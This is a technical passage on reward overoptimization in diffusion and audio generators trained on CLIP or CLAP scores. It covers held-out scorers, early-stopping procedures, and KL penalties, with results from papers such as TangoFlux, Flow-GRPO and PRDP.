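Direct search shows more clearly which sounds CLAP scores highly, because no generator trained on real recordings influences the output, and people have also listened to the results. *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming* (Cherep, Singh and Shand, 2024) presented CTAG, a program that adjusts the 78 settings of a software synthesizer to raise the LAION-CLAP score for a prompt. CTAG uses an evolutionary search of up to 300 rounds because gradients through the synthesizer proved too unstable.

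CTAG's sounds were recognizable, whereas searching over pixels without constraints for a high CLIP score usually produces static. Ten listeners heard sounds CTAG made for ten prompts, such as "chainsaw" and "train horn", and chose each sound's label from a list.

| System | Right label chosen by listeners | Right label chosen by a classifier (50 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 59.5% | 51.6% |
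| CTAG | 56.0% | 26.2% |
| AudioLDM | 34.0% | 17.4% |

AudioGen and AudioLDM are neural generators from 2022 and 2023, so current systems would probably do better. The synthesizer presumably explains most of the difference from the pixel experiments, because with only 78 settings to change, the search has few ways to produce a high-scoring sound that people find meaningless.

The classifier was trained on real recordings and recognized CTAG's sounds far less often than people did. The tests aren't quite comparable, since the listeners heard only ten of the categories, but the gap is much larger for CTAG than for AudioGen, whose sounds are more realistic. Listeners also rated CTAG's sounds as more like artistic interpretations than realistic portrayals, as the researchers intended. A low classifier score can therefore mean that a sound is unusual, even when people can tell what it represents.

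CTAG can't provide much evidence about stacking because it generates single-event sounds, usually two seconds long, and Cherep and colleagues list mixtures of sounds as outside its scope.

In *AutoSynth*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (October 2026) compared CTAG with newer systems. Their own system, also called AutoSynth, uses the audio generator Stable Audio 3 to turn the prompt into a sound, then predicts synthesizer settings and notes that reproduce it. They measured the distance between sound and text, one minus their cosine similarity, with both CLAP and LanguageBind. LanguageBind is a separate model that also places sounds and texts in a shared space, and none of the systems had optimized its score. The two test sets were 128 sound-design prompts written by Gemini and 256 descriptions of real recordings from FSD50K, a public collection of sounds.

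| System | CLAP, Gemini prompts | LanguageBind, Gemini prompts | CLAP, FSD50K | LanguageBind, FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTAG | 0.519 | 0.645 | 0.66 | 0.723 |
| AutoSynth | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.77 | 0.793 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.546 | 0.614 | 0.50 | 0.573 |
| Woosh (audio generator) | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.48 | 0.591 |

(Lower distances are better.)

On the Gemini prompts, CTAG had the smallest CLAP distance, smaller even than those of the two neural generators, which aren't limited to a synthesizer. When measured with LanguageBind, CTAG was the worst of these four. Its difference of 0.007 from AutoSynth may be due to chance, but CTAG no longer had the clear lead it had on CLAP. Wu and colleagues conclude that CTAG's CLAP scores alone don't establish how well its sounds match the text.

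On FSD50K, CTAG beat AutoSynth by a wide margin on both scorers, so its advantage there probably wasn't just an artifact of CLAP. Both methods fell far behind the neural generators, partly because a synthesizer can't easily imitate speech or street noise. The mismatch between the two scorers appeared on only one of the two test sets.

Ten sound professionals also rated the results. On the Gemini prompts, they rated AutoSynth higher than CTAG for both quality and match with the text. On FSD50K, the two systems tied on match, even though CTAG had much better distances. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor sound may lead people to rate the match lower, and CTAG did have lower predicted production quality on both test sets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CLAP, because AutoSynth had also trained on it, as one of eight parts of its reward.

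Changing the objective can make the search more dependable. *Text2FX* (2024) adjusts audio effects, such as an equalizer and reverb, so that an existing recording fits a description. Maximizing the plain cosine similarity achieved the intended change in 5 of 12 categories of prompts, with very good results in some and very poor ones in others. A directional objective, which scores how well the embedding's movement matches a direction set by the text rather than where the embedding ends up, succeeded in 10. Its changes were subtler, and the plain cosine still did better on some one-word prompts with a single effect. The directional objective's advantage was clearest with longer prompts and with two effects in a row, where the search had more settings to exploit.

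## Independent checks and when to stop training

The reward usually keeps rising after the outputs have stopped improving, so developers need other measurements to notice when this happens. CTAG no longer led AutoSynth under a second scorer, LanguageBind, and a separate judge, AQAScore, supported Resonate's gain from a CLAP reward. Both teams ran these checks on finished systems, but similar checks during training also help developers decide when to stop.

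### A monitoring procedure

1. Before training starts, set aside a fixed set of prompts that the generator never trains on.
2. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint (a copy of the generator's weights) and generate outputs for the reserved prompts.
3. Log the reward beside a held-out scorer, a distribution metric such as the Fréchet distance, a measure of diversity and the distance from the reference model.
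4. Ask people to compare outputs from several checkpoints without telling them which checkpoint made which output.
5. Keep the last checkpoint at which the independent measures were still improving.

Every checkpoint should start from the same random noise. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), for example, uses the same 64 noise samples per prompt for every model it compares. An easy prompt or a lucky noise sample then helps all the models, which makes small differences between them easier to see. Suppose scores vary between outputs with a standard deviation σ, and two checkpoints' scores for the same prompt and noise have a correlation ρ. Over n outputs, the difference between the two averages has

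standard error = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.1 and n = 500, the standard error is about 0.006 if the scores are uncorrelated and 0.003 if ρ is 0.8. A total gain of 0.02 in CLAP score would be detectable either way, but neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than that.

Methods that backpropagate the reward need frequent checks. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that backpropagating through all the denoising steps caused Stable Diffusion to generate the same image for every prompt within two training epochs.

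Logging diversity can reveal this kind of collapse. One way to measure diversity is to generate several outputs per prompt, embed them with an encoder that the reward doesn't use, and average the distances between them. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), images improved at first and then converged on very similar pictures with high rewards. Randomly switching off 95% of the units in the scorer didn't prevent this. Rewarding differences between images made them more varied but also overly stylized, so diversity seems more useful as a measurement than as part of the reward.

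The distance from the reference model is easy to log for a diffusion model. If both models draw a step from bell curves of the same width σ, the KL divergence of that step is

KL = |μ − μ_ref|² / (2σ²)

where μ and μ_ref are the centres that the current model and the reference model predict. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, get both predictions from one network. They train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, so switching it off restores the original model. The distance alone doesn't tell the developer whether the outputs are better or worse. But if it keeps growing while the reward hardly moves, further training probably adds more risk than benefit.

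Human comparisons cost more than automatic measures, so the automatic measures can narrow down the checkpoints first. The most useful comparison is often between the checkpoint with the highest reward and the one where the held-out scorer peaked. Raters should answer separate questions about prompt match and quality, since one can improve while the other gets worse. For n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 98/√n percentage points. That is roughly 10 points for 100 comparisons and 4.4 for 500, the number Prabhudesai and colleagues collected per question. It takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from chance.

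A single bad score may be noise, so it makes sense to train for another two or three checkpoints before stopping, then go back to the best one. That checkpoint will look slightly better than it is because it was chosen for its high score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high. Scoring the chosen checkpoint only once, at the end, on a second set of reserved prompts gives a less biased estimate.

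*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a log that shows how hard the last step of the procedure can be. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on the CLIP score alone and tracked three other scorers. ICT measures how well the image matches the text, while HPS and HP predict which images people prefer.

| Scorer | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
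|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

A developer who watched HPS and HP would keep the checkpoint from step 200, which had a little under half of the final CLIP gain, while one who watched only ICT would continue to step 400. ICT and HP were about equally good at predicting people's choices on two datasets (87.6% and 88.5%, against 60.3% for CLIP), so accuracy doesn't show which one to follow. Perhaps the later images matched their prompts better but looked worse. Ba and colleagues' user study didn't include the CLIP-trained model, so we don't know which checkpoint people would have chosen.

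### How independent the second measure is

A held-out scorer is only useful if it doesn't share too many of the reward's mistakes. Think of each score as the true quality plus an error. Suppose both scorers' errors have the same spread and a correlation r. When the optimizer raises the reward's error by e, the held-out scorer's error should rise by about r × e, so

change in held-out score ≈ change in quality + r × e

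For example, suppose the reward rises by 0.05 because quality falls by 0.01 while the error grows by 0.06. If the held-out scorer shares 80% of the added error (r = 0.8), its score rises by 0.038 and the improvement appears real. The held-out score falls only if r is below one sixth. This model is rough, but it suggests that a held-out scorer can detect a modest loss of quality only if its errors are largely independent of the reward's.

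The table lists possible second measures, starting with the least independent.

| Second measure | What it may share with the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another checkpoint of the same model | Architecture and most of the training data | The two CLAP checkpoints in TangoFlux |
| Another scorer fine-tuned from the same CLIP | Everything the original CLIP learned | HPSv2 and PickScore |
| Another family of embedding models | Contrastive training and some of the data | LanguageBind as a check on CTAG |
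| Another kind of judge | Some of the data, sometimes an encoder | AQAScore as a check on Resonate's CLAP reward |
| People | Very little | Blind comparison of checkpoints |

HPSv2 and PickScore are preference reward models trained from the same CLIP model on different collections of human choices. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the original Stable Diffusion had an average HPSv2 score of 0.270. Training on HPSv2 raised it to 0.354, whereas training on PickScore raised it to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the two groups of people had different tastes and HPSv2 favours colourful images. Still, most of what the generator learned from HPSv2 was evidently specific to that scorer.

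The same experiment shows why testing on new prompts can't replace testing with a new scorer. When the researchers trained on HPSv2 with prompts from another dataset, the generator kept 78% of the gain on the test prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues found an even smaller loss with an aesthetic predictor, a small network that rates images from their CLIP embeddings and ignores the prompt. Its average rating rose from 5.73 to 8.94 for the animals in the training prompts, and from 5.64 to 8.71 for new animals. A generator that has learned to exploit a scorer can do so on prompts it has never seen, so reserved prompts mainly show whether it has overfit the training prompts.

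A judge that works differently from the reward model can still share an encoder with it, as LLaVA does with CLIP. It's worth checking which encoder a judge uses before relying on it.

Simple measurements of one property are often more independent of the reward than another neural scorer. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) plots the reward against separate "gold" scores, which fall sharply while the reward climbs. In its text-rendering runs, writing covered a growing share of the picture until the generator was optimizing only for correct text and the rest of the scene deteriorated. Logging the area covered by text would have revealed the problem early. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as typical results of training on PickScore or HPS, and a short program can track sharpness and colour. For audio, the equivalents might be loudness and the number of overlapping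 sounds.

### TangoFlux

TangoFlux, from December 2024, is a useful example of these checks because Hung and colleagues tested it after each round of training. In each of five rounds, they drew 20,000 prompts from the AudioCaps training set, generated five clips per prompt, and made one CLAP-ranked pair per prompt from those clips. They then trained on the pairs for eight epochs. For the main evaluation, they used 886 AudioCaps test prompts.

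One experiment compared training on fresh pairs from the latest model with reusing one fixed set. With fixed pairs, the CLAP score peaked by round two and then fell, while label divergence got worse. By round five, both were worse than after round one. With fresh pairs, the CLAP score rose until round four and label divergence kept trending down. The procedure above would therefore keep round two of the fixed run and round four or five of the fresh run, depending on whether the last drop in label divergence was larger than the noise.

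Fixed pairs become less useful because they show the original model's mistakes, and after a few rounds the generator makes different ones. Hung and colleagues also point to the reference model in DPO, the training method. DPO limits how far the generator moves from its reference, but each round replaces the reference with the latest checkpoint, so repeated training on the same pairs can push the generator further in the same direction each time.

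The fixed run is a slightly unusual case of overoptimization because the CLAP score fell. DPO doesn't maximize this score directly, and its objective can keep improving while new clips get worse. Even a closely related CLAP checkpoint could detect this decline, but it would be much less reliable at detecting clips that exploit CLAP.

The DPO loss has another weakness, since it depends only on the gap between the reconstruction errors of the winning and losing clips. Suppose the error on the winner rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and the error on the loser from 1.0 to 1.5. The gap has grown by 0.3, so the loss improves, although the generator has become worse at reconstructing the winning clip. Hung and colleagues therefore added the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winner:

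loss = DPO loss + flow-matching loss on the winning clip

In the example, the added term raises the loss by 0.2 and offsets some of the incentive. In the experiment, both reconstruction errors still increased in every round, but more slowly than with DPO alone, where the increase sped up after round three. The combined loss gave higher CLAP scores with similar Fréchet distance and label divergence. Developers can log the winner's reconstruction error with almost no extra work, and if it suddenly starts rising faster, that is a reason to examine the outputs.

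This comparison also used fixed pairs, but Hung and colleagues describe the scores as improving across rounds rather than peaking at round two. They measured the scores on AudioCaps training prompts, which may explain the difference. If so, that is a good reason to test on prompts held out from training.

The final model also responded well to best-of-N selection:

| Version | CLAP score | Fréchet distance | Label divergence |
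|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on CLAP-ranked pairs | 0.431 | 80.2 | 1.22 |
| Final model | 0.480 | 75.1 | 1.15 |
| Final model, best of 5 | 0.494 | 74.3 | 1.14 |
| Final model, best of 10 | 0.499 | 75.8 | 1.08 |
| Final model, best of 15 | 0.502 | 75.1 | 1.11 |

Choosing the best of 15 clips raised the CLAP score from 0.480 to 0.502 while the Fréchet distance stayed flat. Most of the gain came from the first five candidates. Label divergence also improved slightly, which suggests the selected clips contained more of the right sounds. An older generator, Tango 2, showed the same pattern. Its CLAP score rose from 0.447 to 0.473 and its label divergence fell from 1.11 to 1.06.

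The CLAP scores in the table are not independent evidence, though, because Hung and colleagues ranked the clips with one LAION-CLAP checkpoint and evaluated them with another from the same family. Some of the rise from 0.431 to 0.480 may come from errors the two checkpoints share. The improvements in Fréchet distance and label divergence are better evidence because those metrics use different audio networks.

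These measures agreed less well on prompts with several sound events. The CLAP score rose by 0.050, about as much as on the whole test set, but label divergence fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.07 on the whole set. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller drop may be due to chance. It could also mean that some of the CLAP gain on complex prompts didn't reflect a better choice of sounds.

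For the listening test, Hung and colleagues wrote 50 new prompts with GPT-4o, each describing three to six events. At least four people rated every clip, with instructions to consider whether the sounds came in the right order. TangoFlux ranked first of four systems for relevance, with an average rank of 1.1 and an Elo score of 1,628. Tango 2 came second with 1,507. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means TangoFlux would win about 67% of comparisons between the two. TangoFlux also ranked first for sound quality, by a smaller margin.

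This is good evidence that the finished system follows complex prompts better than its competitors did. But the listeners didn't hear the model from before the CLAP rounds, or any checkpoint between them, so the test doesn't show how much the CLAP training contributed or whether people would have preferred an earlier checkpoint. Adding the starting model and two intermediate checkpoints to the same test would have answered both questions.

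### When image researchers stopped

Clark and colleagues briefly tried the CLIP score as a reward for image generation. The score rose, but image quality deteriorated after many steps. They studied when to stop training more closely with HPSv2 as the reward and PickScore as the held-out scorer. They evaluated several checkpoints from one run to look for a better compromise, but got better results by keeping the final checkpoint and scaling down its adapter weights. Since both scorers come from the same CLIP model, the comparison may miss faults they share.

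Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped at the seventh epoch when training on rewards such as the aesthetic predictor. They found that images could lose their connection with the prompt beyond a certain score, which is unsurprising because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt. A held-out CLIP score can help detect this, although it isn't fully independent of a predictor that uses CLIP embeddings.

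People also compared the original Stable Diffusion with a model trained using HPSv2, a reward that does consider the prompt. They preferred the trained model's image quality 79.2% of the time and its match with the text 65.6% of the time. Training on a learned reward clearly helped in this case, but a comparison with the original model can't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been even better.

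Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple (2025) used early stopping in *DiT-Air* because HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images. They trained for 4,800 steps on the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores, but give no criterion for stopping there. They report that images had fewer structural artifacts and matched the text better after this training.

Their measurements also show that stopping training whenever the Fréchet distance worsens could be misleading. During reward training, the distance rose from 22.5 to 32.2, but GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, improved from 79.0 to 82.9, and the other scores rose too. The rule would have rejected this model and even the previous stage, in which ordinary training on 1,033 carefully selected images, without a reward model, raised the distance from 13.0 to 22.5. Chen and colleagues attribute such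 increases to a shift in the kind of images the model makes. This is plausible, since attractive, carefully composed pictures differ from typical photographs. But without a blind comparison, it's hard to know how much of the increase during reward training came from style and how much from artifacts.

In other cases, the Fréchet distance is a reasonable guide. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a fast generator to imitate a slow one, rewarding it when its images had embeddings similar to those of the slow generator's images. The reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, so they used the Fréchet distance on held-out data to decide how long to train. Their goal was to reproduce an existing model's images, so a change of style was unwanted. They attribute the drift to changes that the encoder can't detect. The reward no longer controls these changes once the differences it can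 detect are gone.

These stopping points, such as seven epochs in one project and 4,800 steps in another, are hard to compare because they depend on the batch size, learning rate, scorer and generator. Copying a number from a paper is therefore little help. A preset reward level is somewhat easier to compare. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains each method until the aesthetic score approaches 6.0, then compares the other metrics. Otherwise, a method can look safer only because it has optimized the reward less.

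*ReCAST* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found two methods tied on every reward they had trained on, while all four held-out judges gave one of them a higher average score. But that method won only 9 or 10 of 15 matched runs, and a fair coin would give at least 9 heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time. On another task, the same method won 11 to 13 of 15, which is much more convincing. Several training runs are needed to distinguish a real difference in overoptimization from luck.

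### Reading disagreements between measures

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and a related scorer rise, but an unrelated scorer falls | The outputs exploit a weakness that the related scorers share | Look at the outputs with the largest disagreement and return to the last checkpoint before it appeared |
| The reward rises on training prompts but not on reserved ones | The generator has adapted too closely to the training prompts | Use more varied prompts and fresh outputs |
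| Scores for the wrong prompts rise as much as those for the right ones | The outputs have moved closer to text embeddings in general | Don't count the rise as a better match |
| Checks of content improve, but the Fréchet distance gets worse | A change of style, or artifacts | Ask people about quality and content separately |
| All scorers rise, but diversity falls | The generator is converging on a few successful outputs | Go back to a more varied checkpoint and reduce the learning rate |
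| The average rises, but many prompts get worse | Some prompts have reached their limit earlier than others | Log each prompt separately and stop training on those that no longer improve |
| All automatic measures rise, but people prefer an earlier checkpoint | The measures share a flaw | Keep the earlier checkpoint and save the disputed pairs for testing new scorers |
| Automatic measures fall, but people prefer the later checkpoint | The measures penalize unusual outputs that people like | Follow the human result if it holds up on new prompts |

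The causes are only likely ones, and several can occur together. It's worth looking at or listening to a few dozen of the outputs where the measures disagree most before changing the training. A random sample can easily miss a fault that affects 2% of outputs, and the faulty outputs probably have the most suspicious scores.

### What early stopping can't fix

Early stopping depends on a trustworthy second measure, and any measure becomes less trustworthy with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 training settings, saves ten checkpoints from each and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, that is best-of-200 selection on a scorer that was supposed to stay out of the optimization. This selection applies far weaker optimization pressure than gradient training, but it still favours checkpoints that happen to benefit from the scorer's errors. Reserving one measure for the final decision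 reduces this problem. Developers can also test in advance whether a measure detects a known fault by comparing its scores on pairs of clean and deliberately damaged outputs.

A single stopping point also can't suit every prompt. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of rewards, including the highest values, differed greatly between prompts. A score that is easy to reach for one prompt may be almost impossible to reach for another without exploiting the scorer. At any step, training may have gone too far on some prompts while others could still improve.

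An average score can rise even when many images get worse, so Ba and colleagues count how many images improve on all their scorers compared with the original model, and how many get worse on all of them. After training on CLIP alone, 8.1% of images improved on all four scorers and 9.1% got worse on all four. If images were equally likely to improve or get worse on each scorer, and the scorers were independent, each share would be one in sixteen, or 6.3%. The average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.355, although only 52.6% of images scored higher than the original model's, so a few large gains apparently accounted for much of the rise.

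As Ba and colleagues also point out, stopping training doesn't remove the cause of the problem. Another run with the same reward will probably find the same fault, and a stronger generator may find it sooner. In their own system, a vision-language model inspects the images at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the system returns to an earlier checkpoint and removes the scorer responsible before training resumes. With GPT-4o as the inspector, the verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and each check cost about 1.5 cents. The inspector relies on descriptions of faults that the researchers collected beforehand, so it may miss a new one.

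Checkpoints from after the peak are still worth saving because their outputs can help retrain the scorer. Moratelli and colleagues retrained theirs with broken captions.

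## KL penalties and other ties to the original model

A KL penalty limits the generator's drift during training, whereas early stopping lets it drift and has the developer pick a checkpoint to return to. The penalty subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. The reference model almost never produces static, so a generator kept close to it shouldn't either.

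### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, let p be the trained generator's distribution over outputs x, p_ref the reference model's distribution, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J(p) = average of r(x) under p − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here the KL divergence is the average of ln[p(x)/p_ref(x)] under p, and β sets how much reward each nat of it costs. To find the best p, define a new distribution

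p*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β ln[p*(x)/p_ref(x)] + β ln Z. If we put this into J(p), the p_ref terms cancel and leave

J(p) = β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Z doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p = p*, so the objective is highest there. The best generator under this objective is the reference model with every output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, prove the same result for the whole sequence of denoising steps.

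As β shrinks, the exponential increasingly favours the highest-scoring output. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that without any penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on a single output per prompt (or on several, if they tie for the top score). Moving probability from a lower-scoring output to the top one always raises the average reward. The proof also explains why Clark and colleagues couldn't prevent collapse by randomly switching off most of the scorer's units, because the average over all those random versions is itself a fixed reward with its own highest-scoring output.

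Jena and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, which is a little too strong. They prove that diversity disappears at the optimum, but not that the one remaining output is bad. If the reward were perfect, that output would be the best possible picture for the prompt, though with a CLIP reward it would probably resemble the unreadable images that outscore real paintings.

### Choosing β on a cosine scale

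Suppose ordinary outputs for a prompt score 0.45, and the reference model has a 0.001 probability of producing a kind of flawed output that scores 0.75. At the optimum, the flawed output's odds relative to ordinary outputs grow by a factor of exp(0.30/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(3), or about 20, and the flawed output makes up 2% of all outputs. With β = 0.03, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the flawed output makes up 96%.

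| β | Share of flawed outputs | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.451 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.456 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0.536 | 1.4 |
| 0.04 | 64% | 0.643 | 3.8 |
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.737 | 6.4 |

The change from mostly harmless to almost completely flawed takes place between 0.1 and 0.03, a range that a developer could easily skip over by trying β in powers of ten. If q is the flaw's probability under the reference model and Δ its lead in score, it reaches half of all outputs at

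β = Δ / ln[(1 − q)/q]

which is 0.043 in the example. A developer can estimate Δ before training by attacking the scorer directly, as in the pixel experiments, or by looking at the highest scores among many reference outputs. Guessing q is harder, but it matters less because it enters only through a logarithm.

β has the same units as the reward. If β = 0.1 is right for the raw cosine, the equivalent is 0.25 for CLIPScore, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5, and 10 for scores multiplied by 100. Copying a β from a paper without checking the scale of its reward can therefore remove the penalty almost entirely or prevent the generator from learning anything.

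GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so on the cosine scale the penalty acts roughly like one with a weight of β times that standard deviation. Resonate's GRPO training used β = 0.04. If the scores in a group had a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the equivalent β would be only 0.002, and at the optimum the model would produce the flawed output in the example virtually every time. A run with this setting can still go well if it stops long before the optimum or never samples the flaw. The penalty also weakens relative to the reward as training makes the outputs in each group more alike, because the standard deviation of their scores falls.

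Implementations can also scale β differently. The training code in *PRDP* averages the log-probability ratios over 50 denoising steps, whereas the formula adds them up, so a β of 10 in the code corresponds to 0.2 in the formula. Logging the divergence that a setting produces is safer than relying on the value of β.

### How the penalty is computed

A language model can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model can't practically calculate the probability of an image, because many denoising paths can lead to the same image and nobody can add them all up. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) therefore penalizes the paths instead of the finished images. It applies the formula given earlier for logging the distance, |μₜ − μₜ,ref|²/(2σₜ²), to each denoising step, adds up the results and multiplies the total by β.

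Fan and colleagues prove that this sum, averaged over the trained model's samples, is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the finished images. A model whose images differ greatly from the original model's is therefore always penalized, but so is one that reaches the same images by a different path. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* makes the related criticism that the usual penalty for flow models constrains how they sample, not the distribution of their outputs.

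The formula doesn't work with a deterministic sampler. Each model then has exactly one next point for a given input, so σₜ is zero and any difference between the models' points makes the divergence infinite. Policy gradients also need randomness to try out different outputs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this for flow models by adding noise at every step and correcting the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of half-finished images at each stage stays the same as without the noise.

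For this randomized sampler, let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), and let v and v_ref be the two models' predicted velocities. The KL divergence of one step is

KL = (Δt/2) × (σₜ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σₜ)² × |v − v_ref|²

Flow-GRPO sets σₜ = 0.7 × √(t/(1 − t)), and the formula then simplifies to

KL ≈ 1.58 × Δt × (1 − t)/t × |v − v_ref|²

The penalty for the same difference in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished, as at t = 0.9, when it is still mostly noise. This makes the penalty weakest in the early steps, which determine the overall composition.

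Lowering the noise factor from 0.7 to 0.1 slowed Flow-GRPO's learning, and raising it to 1.0 brought no improvement. At much higher values, training failed completely because the images became too poor to earn any reward.

### Training with and without the penalty

No published experiment appears to compare training on a plain CLIP or CLAP similarity with and without a KL penalty. The closest experiments use rewards built on CLIP, such as aesthetic predictors and preference reward models.

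Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an aesthetic predictor as the reward, using 45 animal names as prompts and 250 epochs of 512 images each. DDPO, the policy gradient method of Black and colleagues, has no KL penalty, and it produced similar images for all the animals. PRDP, their own method, includes the penalty in its objective. It generates two images per prompt and trains the model so that the difference between their log-probability ratios equals the difference in reward divided by β. (The normalizing constant Z is the same for both images, so it cancels.) With β = 0.1, the images were as bad as DDPO's, and their aesthetic score was even higher. With β = 10, the images looked better than the original model's and still showed the right animals. HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account unlike the aesthetic predictor, confirmed that the images still matched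 their prompts.

The comparison between the two values of β is more convincing than the one between PRDP and DDPO, which differ in more than the penalty. But it is an easy case for the penalty, because the reward did not depend on the prompt and all the information about the prompt had to come from the reference model. For HPSv2 and PickScore, the same researchers used a β of only 0.00003 in a run of similar size. The range of the scores explains only a small part of that difference, so the researchers evidently needed much less protection with rewards that depend on the prompt.

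In *DPOK*, Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, a preference reward model, as the training reward and tested the KL penalty on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit". Training with the penalty gave a high reward and a high aesthetic score, while some images from training without it had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Training on 183 varied prompts with the penalty raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score stayed about the same (5.31 before, 5.35 after).

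*Flow-GRPO* has the most detailed comparison. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. The first uses a detector to check objects, counts and positions, as in the GenEval benchmark. The second checks whether the image contains the requested text, and the third is PickScore. The researchers then measured quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, using several scorers, including DeQA, which rates visual distortions.

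| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.63 (objects), 0.59 (text), 21.72 (PickScore) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects and positions | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects and positions | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text in the image | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text in the image | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
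| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For the first two rewards, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the reward. Both are simple checks that ignore most of the picture, so quality could fall a long way without lowering them. With PickScore, average quality was fine even without the penalty, perhaps because PickScore overlaps with the scorers used for the evaluation. But the images had collapsed into one style, and different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures, which average scores alone would not reveal. With the penalty, the images stayed varied.

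Training can improve quality without making the output match the prompt more closely. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), training on PickScore with the penalty raised PickScore and other preference scores, but the model's CLIP score was 27.81, compared with 27.99 for the original model.

### Whether the penalty only slows things down

A run with a KL penalty gains reward more slowly, so a fair test has to compare runs at the same reward. The evidence conflicts on whether the penalty still helps in such comparisons.

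Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Their runs with the penalty took longer but reached nearly the same reward as those without it, with much higher quality. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a different type of flow model. GenEval accuracy rose at a similar pace with β = 0.01 and with no penalty, reaching 0.93 after 3,300 steps, but most other scores were significantly better with the penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports instead that the penalty mainly changes the timescale, and that runs with and without it exploit the reward in similar ways once they reach comparable rewards. Its example images from training on GenEval alone had simplified compositions and missing backgrounds.

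The evidence that the penalty helps is somewhat stronger, because the first two papers give scores at matched rewards, while the third describes how the images look. The theory allows for both results. Among all distributions with a given average reward, p* is the one closest to the reference model. If small changes to ordinary pictures can achieve that reward, a strong enough penalty steers training towards them. But if the flawed outputs are the closest to the reference model that can achieve it, the generator will still produce them with the penalty, only later in training.

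### When the reference model holds back improvement

The penalty depends on how unusual an output is for the reference model, not on whether it is good. In the earlier example, β = 0.1 held the flawed output to 2%. If the reference model gets a difficult prompt right with a probability of 0.001, and a correct image scores 0.55 instead of 0.45, then correct images would make up only 0.3% of outputs at the optimum, so the β that protects against the flaw also prevents almost all of the improvement.

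In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to a fixed reference model and add that the penalty can come to dominate training as the generator improves and moves away from that model. Their method changes the penalty in two ways. First, it penalizes only the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy. To find them, it takes the share of the batch that each image beats on the reward and subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the reward but only 40% and 50% on the other scorers gets 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which is suspiciously high. One that beats 95%, 90% and 88% gets 0.06 and will probably not be penalized.

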